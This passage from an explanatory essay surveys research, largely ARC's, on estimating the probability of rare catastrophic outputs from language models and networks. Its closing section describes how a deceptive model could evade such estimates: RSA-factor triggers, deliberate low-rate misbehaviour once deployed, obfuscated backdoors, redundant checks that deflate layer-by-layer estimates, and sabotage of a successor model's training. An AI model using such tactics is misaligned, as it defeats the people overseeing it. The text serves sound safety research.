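Extrapolation suits this example because cryptographers designed SHA-256 to look random and have spent years looking for patterns in it. Nobody has studied the inside of a trained network as thoroughly. The example shows that an estimate can succeed where every search fails, but Quadratic Logit Decomposition has not yet done so on a real model.

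ARC's other reason is that developers can train a model to make an estimate smaller, if the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the bad output and training the model not to respond to them in that way. This is adversarial training, which developers already use, and it stops helping once they can't find any more failures. Lowering an estimated probability is a more general form of adversarial training because developers can also use extrapolated estimates. These can be above zero even when nobody has found a failure, so developers can still use them to work out how to change the weights.

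Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, considers this use more promising than treating the estimates as real probabilities. An attacker could look for input distributions with a high estimated risk, rather than individual failures, and developers could train the model to lower the estimate on each distribution. But Matolcsi warns that the estimate would have to be very reliable. Otherwise, errors in the estimate may let training lower it without lowering the risk. With Quadratic Logit Decomposition, for example, training could make the extremes of a and b coincide more often, which the method can't detect.

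### A rematch without the correction

Wu and Hilton's correction for estimates of zero uses the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a new model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeats the comparison without that correction and introduces a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero, with an adjustable penalty for estimates that are too low. It also fixes a bug in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improves that method's results.

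Parulekar and Liu add a fifth method, which reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 recorded activations and ranks them by how close the target's logit comes to being the highest. It keeps the top 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, moves each copy at random without letting it fall below the cut-off, and repeats the process. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 stages. The random moves follow a distribution they fitted to ordinary activations, with thicker tails than a bell curve. Like the extrapolation methods, this one doesn't need an input that produces the target.

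The ranking reversed, and the two search methods had the highest average losses on all three models. This loss penalized overestimates and underestimates roughly equally. On the four-layer model, the averages were 707 and 380 for the search methods, 47 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 28 for the new method. With a heavier penalty for underestimates, similar to Wu and Hilton's, Quadratic Logit Decomposition performed best on all three models because it tends to overestimate.

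The search methods did badly because they often failed to find the target and returned an estimate of zero. The penalty for a zero depends on a constant in the new loss, and the search methods' losses fell steeply when Parulekar and Liu increased that constant. The new method also took three to seven times as long per target as the search methods, and 300 to 400 times as long as Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

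Wu and Hilton's ranking shows how informative a method's estimates are when they can be corrected against known answers, while Parulekar and Liu's shows how good the estimates are without correction. A safety team with a new model is closer to the second situation. The team could fit a correction on more common outputs, whose probabilities it can measure by sampling, but it would have to assume that the method makes similar errors on rarer ones.

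### Can anyone estimate the probability of a long output?

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token outputs are unrealistic, since developers could block a dangerous token with a filter. They worry about behaviour that involves long texts or plans. Matolcsi doubts that estimates will ever work for such behaviour, and asks how likely ChatGPT is, when prompted with ten words chosen at random from an English dictionary, to reply with at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". Matolcsi considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible, because a story could drift to that ending in so many unlikely ways. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

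A related problem arises even with short outputs. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. The probability of catastrophic behavior depends heavily on whether these properties tend to occur together, as with the 20 features inside the engineering assistant M. But in this case that depends on the people who write prompts, so an analyst may find no evidence of it in the model.

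According to Matolcsi, ARC usually replies that, to avoid catastrophe, an estimate only has to reflect what the model knows about the probability, even if it isn't accurate in absolute terms. For example, a deceptive model waiting for a signal has some expectation of how often the signal will come. Matolcsi finds this standard unclear. If it refers to knowledge that training has built into the weights, Matolcsi still can't explain what that would mean for the 100-word reply. If it refers to a probability that the model uses in its plans, the problem is to extract a hidden belief, and calculating with distributions of activations doesn't obviously help.

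Several groups have since estimated the probability of long outputs, but only for fixed prompts, with the model choosing its words at random as chatbots normally do. In the ICML conference paper *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most predictable answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests.

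Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities by importance sampling. They compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless text and add the difference to its activations as it writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. They draw answers from this unsafe version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. To stop the weights from varying too much, they can blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few words. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling and can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

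Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on the estimated chance of a harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobia and 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. Matolcsi's question is about the average over all prompts of ten random words, so an answer would have to account for a few unusual prompts that might contribute most of the risk.

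Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them more often. They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the computation used for training. On the smaller model, 128 samples were typically enough to put 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. An earlier method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), takes a random walk through complete texts. It found no events rarer than about 10⁻⁵ in Yang and colleagues' tests.

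Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate rare-event probabilities without changing the model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their program writes many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely each seems to lead to the rare event. It copies answers in promising groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. They prove that the estimate is right on average, even if the program's likelihood estimates for unfinished answers are poor.

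These results weaken Matolcsi's claim that such questions are impossible to answer, at least for a fixed prompt and an output that a modified sampler can produce. They don't support extrapolation, because each method has to generate examples of the rare output. Matolcsi describes Wu and Hilton's experiment as a negative result for ARC's approach. The approach has no results for long outputs, and nobody has yet shown that an estimate like Quadratic Logit Decomposition works for a 100-word reply.

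### Accuracy beyond the reach of sampling

The evidence for all these estimates comes from cases where researchers could also count how often the output occurred. Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs would produce a target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ only about four times, so even their "true" value has a typical error of about 48%. For a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the same precision would take a million times as many runs. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 random answers per request and left out requests for which none was harmful. Some of their estimates are much too low to check with that many answers. For example, they estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, which means one expected failure in about 200 billion answers.

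Agreement between repeated estimates doesn't show that they are right. When Parulekar and Liu ran their staged method five times on the same target token, the results usually agreed closely. But across different targets, the standard deviation of the errors was between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, so the method often made a similar error on a particular token each time.

Much of that error depends on the assumed shape of the tail. Parulekar and Liu tried several shapes on 12 hexadecimal targets for the two-layer model. With a bell curve, the estimates for 11 of the 12 targets were at least 1,000 times too low. With the thicker tail they used in the main experiment, only one estimate was that far off, and with a still thicker tail, none were. Thick tails had already done better than a bell curve in tests on more common tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so sampling can give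 some guidance about rarer events.

That guidance becomes less dependable as events get rarer. Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimates the rarest targets more than the others, even within the range that Wu and Hilton could check. A correction fitted at 10⁻⁵ would therefore be wrong at 10⁻⁹, and at 10⁻¹⁵ nobody could measure the error.

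## Estimating a network's average output from its weights

Failures with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ are too rare to count, so confidence in an estimate that low has to come from the method behind it. Since 2025 ARC has worked on estimating a network's average output from its weights, a problem where researchers can check the answers. The goal is to be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. A failure probability is one such average, because the detector C outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else.

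In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center illustrates the possible gain over random sampling with a detector that raises the alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million, and an analyst has deduced from the structure of M, C and D that the three are independent. The probability of an alarm is therefore (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this probability, while measuring each condition separately takes about a million runs, or three million in total.

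Three million runs are too few for a reliable estimate. In a million runs, a one-in-a-million event has a 37% chance of never appearing, so there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three conditions never appears and the estimate is zero. Measuring each condition to within about 10% takes 100 million runs, which is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸. The larger risk is that the conditions aren't independent. Sampling can't check this, because even two of the conditions, if independent, would occur together only once in 10¹² runs.

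### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants an algorithm, which it calls a mechanistic estimator, that exploits whatever structure a network has, including structure too complicated for a person to follow. The estimator works from the weights and doesn't use the inputs it has tried as evidence about the rest, just as the coin-flip estimate for the Liouville function didn't use 1,000 values as evidence about the others. Even if it tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it can't return 1 without an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. ARC expects a short explanation to exist whenever a network does always output 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

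The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always keep up with sampling. It says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting θ of the weights has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. For any number N, G must then meet two conditions:

- **Time:** G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on N inputs.
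- **Error:** G's squared error is no larger than sampling would typically have with N inputs, which is the variance of the output divided by N.

As it stands, there is an easy way to cheat. The explanation could consist of the sentence "the average output is 0.42", and G could copy the number. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context c, and asks G for the average over x with c held fixed. The error condition becomes

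average over c of (G's estimate − true average over x)² ≤ (average over c of the variance over x) ÷ N.

The explanation π has to be fixed before c is drawn at random. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many for π to list an answer for each. G only has to be accurate on average over c, because some contexts might encode an arbitrary program that π contains no information about.

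ARC believes the principle because it thinks any gap between a rough estimate and the truth is due to either structure or chance. Suppose a rough estimate is that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but it does so only 49% of the time. If the gap arises because several gates share inputs, π can identify those gates and G can correct for them. But it may be that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 settings happen to give 1. π can't explain that coincidence, but it can specify that the other 90 bits don't matter, which leaves G with 1,024 cases to run. If G has time for only 512, it counts those and assumes that half of the rest give 1, which is only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC asks its estimators only to match sampling in general. It expects them to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

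So far the principle is only that π exists. In a second version, for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that follows the same training run, takes about as long, and builds π while training builds θ. ARC also proposes following the training run as a remedy when a network's behavior is hidden in its weights. Explaining a model might then take as much compute as training it, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

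G doesn't have to check that π is true. For example, training might try many settings and keep one whose average is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can report this because it followed the search, but it can't give a short proof. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the explaining algorithm, whereas one can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

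ARC's most developed result is about untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons. In each layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple function to it, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, and so are the inputs, which follow a bell curve. The task is to estimate each output's average over these inputs for one particular set of weights. The estimator gets no explanation of the network, since random weights should have no structure that needs one.

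The method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues had proposed in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The version that stops at second order works as follows:

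1. Start with the inputs, which have average 0, variance 1 and no correlation.
2. Apply the first layer's weights. The averages, variances and covariances of the sums follow by exact arithmetic. For example, a neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8 on two inputs has average 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.
3. Apply ReLU, treating each sum as a bell curve. The neuron in the example then has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. For each pair of neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that each one is positive. A covariance of 0.1 becomes 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025.
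4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every later layer.
5. Return the averages at the output.

The rule for pairs in step 3 is an approximation. If both neurons have variance 1, the exact answer in the example is 0.0258, so the rule's answer is 3% too low. With a covariance of 0.96, the rule would give 0.24 when the exact answer is 0.32. But in a random network with n neurons per layer, the typical correlation between two neurons is only about 1/√n, or 0.06 at a width of 256.

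The bell curves are also an approximation. After ReLU, about half of a neuron's values are zero, so their distribution is far from a bell curve. But each neuron in the next layer adds up hundreds of these values, and such sums are close to a bell curve again. Higher-order cumulants describe the remaining difference. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the layer width, so doubling the width at K = 3 makes the error eight times smaller. This requires many numbers, since a layer of 256 neurons has 256³, or about 17 million, third-order entries. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store them that reduces the running time by a factor of about n.

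The method also has to treat a neuron's relation to itself separately, because the neuron's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Without this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

### Accuracy and cost against sampling

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of any fixed depth, their faster version matches the average squared error of sampling, up to a constant factor, in about 1/n of the time. This holds only when the target error is no larger than the error from sampling about n² inputs. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it guarantees nothing at any particular width. It also covers only networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, although the team expects to be able to extend it.

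Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion random inputs, for five random ReLU networks with a width of 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same number of arithmetic operations, and with four, 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4. The method's error seems to grow roughly as the Kth power of the depth, whereas sampling gets no worse in deeper networks. For the same running time, the method often does worse than sampling, which the team blames on unoptimised code.

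ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026 to find a method that works on deep networks. Entrants get the weights of random networks and a fixed budget of operations, and they may use any method, including sampling. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the operation budget used, or by one half if that share is smaller. ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes and scheduled the results for 1 October.

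Entrants' own reports from the summer don't clearly support ARC's expectation. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers, and at least two entrants ran them on a fixed set of inputs. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) uses the fact that doubling the input of these networks doubles the output, which reduces the problem to an average over directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses a set of directions that would give the exact average for any polynomial up to degree five. On 50 public test networks, this entry's score was 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference, which uses ordinary random sampling.

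By ARC's definition this method isn't mechanistic, because it uses the outputs on chosen inputs to estimate the outputs on all others. This does no harm in a random network, but a deceptive model could behave well just on a fixed list of test inputs. For the second phase, with 16 wider layers, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports that mixing three parts covariance propagation with one part sampling scored about 25% better than its baseline.

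### An average over networks is not a guarantee about one

The theorem limits the squared error averaged over all random networks. An average of 10⁻⁸ could mean an error of 0.1 for one network in a million and perfect estimates for the rest, since 10⁻⁶ × 0.1² = 10⁻⁸. Weights drawn at random would rarely produce one of these exceptions. But training selects weights for how the network behaves, so it may produce one, and the theorem doesn't limit the error for any particular trained network.

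The version of the principle with an explaining algorithm would be more relevant, because it averages over runs of the actual training procedure. If it held, at most 1% of runs could produce a model for which the estimate's squared error was more than 100 times the average. A developer could then treat a bad estimate as unlikely.

A second weakness is that squared error is a poor measure of accuracy for rare events. Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁵ and the budget allows a billion runs. The output is 0 or 1, so its variance is also about 10⁻¹⁵, and the principle allows a squared error of 10⁻²⁴. This corresponds to an error of 10⁻¹², a thousand times the probability itself. An estimator that always returns zero would pass, as it would whenever the probability is below 1/N, where N is the number of runs. An estimator can therefore match sampling by this measure and still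 give the catastrophe a probability of zero. To be useful for safety, it has to beat sampling by a wide margin on these rare events.

Wu and colleagues tested this on random networks by estimating how often an output neuron's value exceeds 3. Their method used about as many operations as N = 5,695 random runs, so 1/N was about 2 × 10⁻⁴. For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, the typical error was under 30%. The method outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below that, no method was much better than answering zero. This is a real improvement on counting, but a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is another seven orders of magnitude lower, and these networks were untrained.

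### Trained networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the result for random networks is part of the base case. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update the estimator's information after each step of training.

Cumulant propagation can't be applied unchanged to trained networks, because training can make particular high-order relations important. Suppose 20 neurons each take the value +1 or −1, and the last is always the product of the other 19. Any 19 of them look like independent coin flips, so only a cumulant of order 20 reveals the connection. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁴⁸ entries of that order, so the explanation would have to specify which ones to track. One idea is that the explanation could describe a more structured random process, from which the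 trained weights could be a typical draw. ARC doubts that this idea works in its present form.

A related problem appeared in a small experiment where Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. They adjusted its weights to lower the estimated error rather than the error measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that sampling errors are random and tend to cancel over many steps, whereas the estimator's errors may push the weights in the same direction each time.

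ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models released in January 2026, shows how hard it is to analyze even tiny trained networks. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ change from one region of the plane to another. The sign is always right in most regions, but in two regions the coefficients would have to be equal for a perfect answer, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

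The same approach, with some shortcuts from symmetry, roughly matched sampling for a model with 32 parameters but failed for one with 432. The 432-parameter model reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One, for instance, approximately stores the largest number seen up to the step before last. Most of the others have too many connections for this kind of analysis, and the small errors in each approximation add up. ARC's researchers understood enough to build a larger model by hand that is right 99% of the time, but not enough to estimate the trained model's accuracy as well as sampling does.

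They posed this as an open challenge and said that solving it for most of the larger models would be a major breakthrough. A method has to succeed on average over many slightly altered copies of the model, because a single estimate could be close by chance. Gross and colleagues proved accuracy bounds for networks about 20 times larger, but testing a few thousand random inputs would have given a more accurate figure.

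Wu and colleagues note that if the matching sampling principle is true, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. That goal is far beyond a 432-parameter model, and this gap is the best reason to doubt the whole programme.

### Inputs from the real world

In all of this work, the inputs follow a known formula. A deployed model's inputs come mostly from people, and no formula describes what they will type. In Matolcsi's example of the untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts, suppose that testers can examine only 10,000 prompts and that each property appears in two of them. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But angry users may well write prompts with all three, and the chance could then be millions of times higher. Even if none of the 10,000 prompts has all three,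 the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three.

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center accepts that nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, so someone has to count the requests. Winer argues that counting is safe because training has optimised the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature in that way. Researchers can therefore learn about the world from samples, as long as they don't judge the model by samples of its behaviour. Winer makes an exception for data that someone might have poisoned.

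Even a few samples can help estimate the rate of a failure that none of them shows. Suppose that an input follows a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown average, which happens to be 0, and that a model fails whenever the input exceeds 4. The true failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so 100 samples would almost certainly include no failure. But they would typically give the average to within 0.1, which puts the calculated failure rate between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. This works only if the input still follows the bell curve far out in the tail, where there are no samples to check it.

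Winer's argument addresses deception better than accuracy. Nothing in nature is optimised to hide a correlation between rudeness and dishonesty, but 10,000 prompts may still be too few to detect it. The argument also fits jailbreak prompts less well than other inputs, because people optimise them to cause failures, so they warrant the same suspicion as the model.

It is also unclear how to separate facts about the world from facts about the model. An estimator that is allowed to learn facts from data could learn "this model always behaves well" as one of them, which would defeat its purpose. Christiano proposes preferring simple facts. It is a simple fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", whereas a statement about everything a model does is about as complicated as the model. ARC has spent little time on these questions, and Christiano thinks they can wait until ARC can explain networks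 in purely computational settings.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and explained the decision in *Returning to ARC*. The plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behaviour of a network with trillions of parameters. Christiano thinks this is "very likely", because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result they have found. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. People have both discovered and explained mathematical patterns by hand, so a search like the one that trains a network might also be able to explain the network. Christiano puts the odds that this second bet is right at "less than 50-50".

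Mathematicians probably needed decades to explain Chebyshev's bias. This is evidence against the second bet, because ARC has to find its explanations about as fast as developers train new models.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically, handling models trained on real data, and answering questions that sampling can't. Success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but because it is unlikely, Christiano expects the next few years of work to lower that risk only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Christiano regards the work as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which Christiano considers 20–30% likely. If ARC's approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance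 of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

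## A deceptive model that hides its failures from the estimate

A deceptive model has a reason to hide its failures, unlike the networks in ARC's experiments. An estimate protects people from such a model only if the model can't stay dangerous while keeping the estimate low.

### A trigger that nobody can write down

Christiano's example of such a model uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. The model behaves well until an input contains those primes, which it can check with one multiplication, and then it behaves badly. Christiano calls the example "simple but silly" in a passage quoted in the online discussion *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*. But it defeats adversarial training, because even red-teamers who understand the model perfectly can't make it misbehave without factoring RSA-2048. Someone may publish the factors years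 later, and an input containing them would then trigger the bad behavior.

An estimate of p doesn't help either, because the testers have to build the input distribution D beforehand. The factors have about 1,024 binary digits each, and there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of that length. Even if every input in D contained a random prime of that length, the chance that it was a correct factor would be about 10⁻³⁰⁵. The testers could instead build D using a factoring program that sometimes succeeds by luck, but with any computer available to them, the chance would still be extremely small.

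An estimator that returned 10⁻³⁰⁵ would be right about D and useless for safety. That estimate is 290 orders of magnitude below the 10⁻¹⁵ that was low enough for the ratio argument, but the argument also requires a limit K on how much more likely an input is in use than under D. If the factors became public and appeared in one query in a million, K would be about 10²⁹⁹. The argument would then correctly bound the failure rate at one in a million, but nobody could have known K in advance.

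A higher p doesn't even mean that such a model is more dangerous. A commenter in the same discussion imagines a model that misbehaves when it sees a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. The probability that a random text has such a hash is 2⁻⁵¹², or about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, so p is roughly 10¹⁵⁰ times higher than for the RSA trigger. Yet this model is probably harmless, because nobody knows a feasible way to find such a text and there may not be one.

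People are making progress on factoring. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes how an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs) to factor an 896-bit number. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks these records, this took about 30 GPU-years. On 1 December 2026, the site still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that factoring it with the same method would take about 10¹² GPU-years. A mathematical advance could change that. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If a model learned to factor RSA-2048 itself, it would not need anyone to publish the factors first.

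A deceptive model would need a puzzle that is too hard for its testers but that someone will solve later. RSA-1024 may be too easy. Factoring it would take about 900 GPU-years by the website's estimate, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports further savings, so testers with a large budget could factor it and add the factors to D. The testers also need to find out which puzzle the model uses, and the signal might not be mathematical. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a model could rely on a prediction based on "arcane sociological principles".

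Testers could also update D after deployment. Once the factors of RSA-2048 are public, the testers can show them to a copy of the model and see what it proposes. This works only if they think to do this and get the factors before the deployed model does.

### Does a deceptive model give itself away by mistake?

ARC replies that a deceptive model sometimes errs, and so fails far more often than a benign one. This is a good reply when the model relies on impressions, like Hilton's model that infers the date from the news. If such a model wrongly concludes once in 10¹² test inputs that it is time to act, and a benign model takes a catastrophic action by accident once in 10⁴⁰, even a crude estimate could be enough to tell them apart.

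The reply also works against a model that misbehaves at random. The Alignment Research Center points out that models usually spend more time in use than in training, so a model could deliberately misbehave at a low, constant rate that might let it pass the tests and still fail in use. At a rate of one in 10¹¹, a billion test runs would have a 1% chance of exposing it, but a trillion queries in use would almost certainly include a failure. An estimator accurate to within a factor of 1,000 would catch this model, while sampling would probably miss it.

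Checking the RSA factors by multiplying them, however, leaves no room for misjudgement. The RSA trigger adds about 10⁻³⁰⁵ to the accident rate the model would have anyway, so no realistic estimate could distinguish this model from a benign one. To get this certainty, the deceptive model has to ignore every other opportunity, and its signal may never come.

### Using what the model knows

For such triggers, ARC hopes to base the estimate on information in the model or its training process. A model that acts only when it sees the factors presumably assigns a meaningful probability to their appearing. If that probability is 5% over its deployment, an estimator with the same information could assign 5% to the single event "an input contains the factors", without specifying any of the factors' digits. The estimated risk over the deployment would rise from practically zero to 5%.

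Random sampling can't do this because it needs actual inputs. A heuristic estimator also has trouble, because any digits it fills in are almost certainly wrong and will fail the model's multiplication check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the general dilemma. If an estimator considers only activations that some real input could produce, it will usually return zero for a trigger it can't construct. If it also allows impossible combinations of activations, it may be badly wrong when a model checks its own calculations, because it gives each check some chance of failing even though the checks always pass. ARC's tentative answer is to track only summary properties, such as averages and correlations, which don't reveal any particular contradiction, but it has no finished method for doing so.

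Matolcsi finds this standard unclear and also sees a practical problem with it. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. Gravity is the best explanation of both facts, but rediscovering physics could take an estimator far more computation than training did. An estimator that instead accepts every learned regularity without explanation may also accept "this model behaves nicely when asked to". When Matolcsi worked at ARC, the plan was to write a scoring rule that would direct effort to the facts that matter, but nobody knew how to write one. Matolcsi also never understood how ARC could aim to explain an AI's real success rate using only what the AI knows about the world.

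Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan has changed. In a purely computational setting such as chess, ARC now wants to explain everything the network has learned, so it needs no rule for choosing. Facts about the outside world would come from a separate learned model, which must predict the data well enough to account for the AI's training loss. Christiano expects this to capture at least everything the AI could have learned about the world, because the AI learned by lowering the same loss.

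This answers part of Matolcsi's objection, since it replaces a vague idea of knowledge with a procedure that someone could try. But two models can reach the same loss without learning the same facts. If the prospects for factoring RSA-2048 affect one word in a billion of the training text, a separate model that didn't learn about them would have almost the same loss as one that did, and a deceptive AI needs only a few such facts.

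### Weights that resist analysis

Even if the information is in the weights, an estimator may be unable to extract it. Cryptographers study obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how. With the standard version, called indistinguishability obfuscation, no feasible computation can tell which of two equal-size programs was obfuscated if both give the same output for every input. According to the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe this kind of obfuscation is possible.

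Obfuscation of this kind can also hide the difference between a safe program and one that misbehaves on a single input, as long as nobody can find that input. An efficient estimator given only the finished programs can't tell them apart, so it can't flag the dangerous one without also flagging the safe one. Cryptographers have also shown how a malicious trainer could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, that no feasible test could detect in certain simple machine-learning models.

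These results assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, an assumption that new findings can weaken or strengthen. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on some problems about structured lattices. But other findings in the same collection strengthened the case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices, so testers shouldn't assume that obfuscation is impossible.

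Hilton's talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* uses backdoors as a worst case, in which an attacker has to produce a model that behaves almost exactly like an ordinary one except on a trigger that only the attacker knows. The attacker stands in for a training process that happens to produce a deceptive model. ARC's paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* turns this into a formal game, in which a defender receives the altered function and has to recognise a randomly chosen trigger when it arrives. An efficient defender can win if the functions are simple enough to learn efficiently from examples, but if secure obfuscation exists, no efficient defender can win for general logic circuits of moderate size. The second result is discouraging because the defender gets to see the trigger, whereas an estimator has to work before the trigger arrives.

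There is no evident reason for ordinary training to produce cryptographic obfuscation. But a deceptive model that helped build its successor might introduce it deliberately, and the Alignment Research Center counts sabotage of a newer model's training among the risks.

Much simpler tricks defeat some current estimators. In an example that the Alignment Research Center credits to Thomas Read, a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function h of its input, calculates h again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers match. The answers always match, but an estimator that works layer by layer keeps no record of where the first answer came from. It therefore treats the answers as two independent coin flips and puts the probability of a match at 50%.

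A deceptive model could exploit this error. Suppose it repeats the trick with 50 different functions and misbehaves only when its real condition holds (say, the year is 2032 or later) and all 50 pairs match. The extra checks always pass, so the true failure rate stays the same, but the estimate falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. ARC's remedy is to notice that the two layers do the same calculation and to model the whole network at once. The model could then calculate h in two ways that look different, and deciding whether two circuits always agree is very hard in general.

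ARC's broader answer is the explaining algorithm, which would run alongside training and add a corresponding piece of information to the explanation π whenever the model learned something. Suppose a model discovered a compound that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. The estimator would receive this fact too, so its estimate could reflect the danger in a plan to sell the compound, even if no human knew of it. ARC considers it infeasible to extract all such facts from a finished model but thinks an algorithm could probably collect them during training.

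Suppose, for example, that M fails whenever its input satisfies a formula with 30 variables and 200 clauses of three variables each. If the clauses are random, treating them as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². But whoever wrote the formula may have chosen a secret setting of the variables and kept only clauses that it satisfies. At least one of the 2³⁰ settings then makes M fail, so p is at least 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 370 times the estimate. An estimator with a record of how the author chose the clauses could make this correction immediately. Without the record, a computer could find the setting by trying every possibility for 30 variables, but not for 300.

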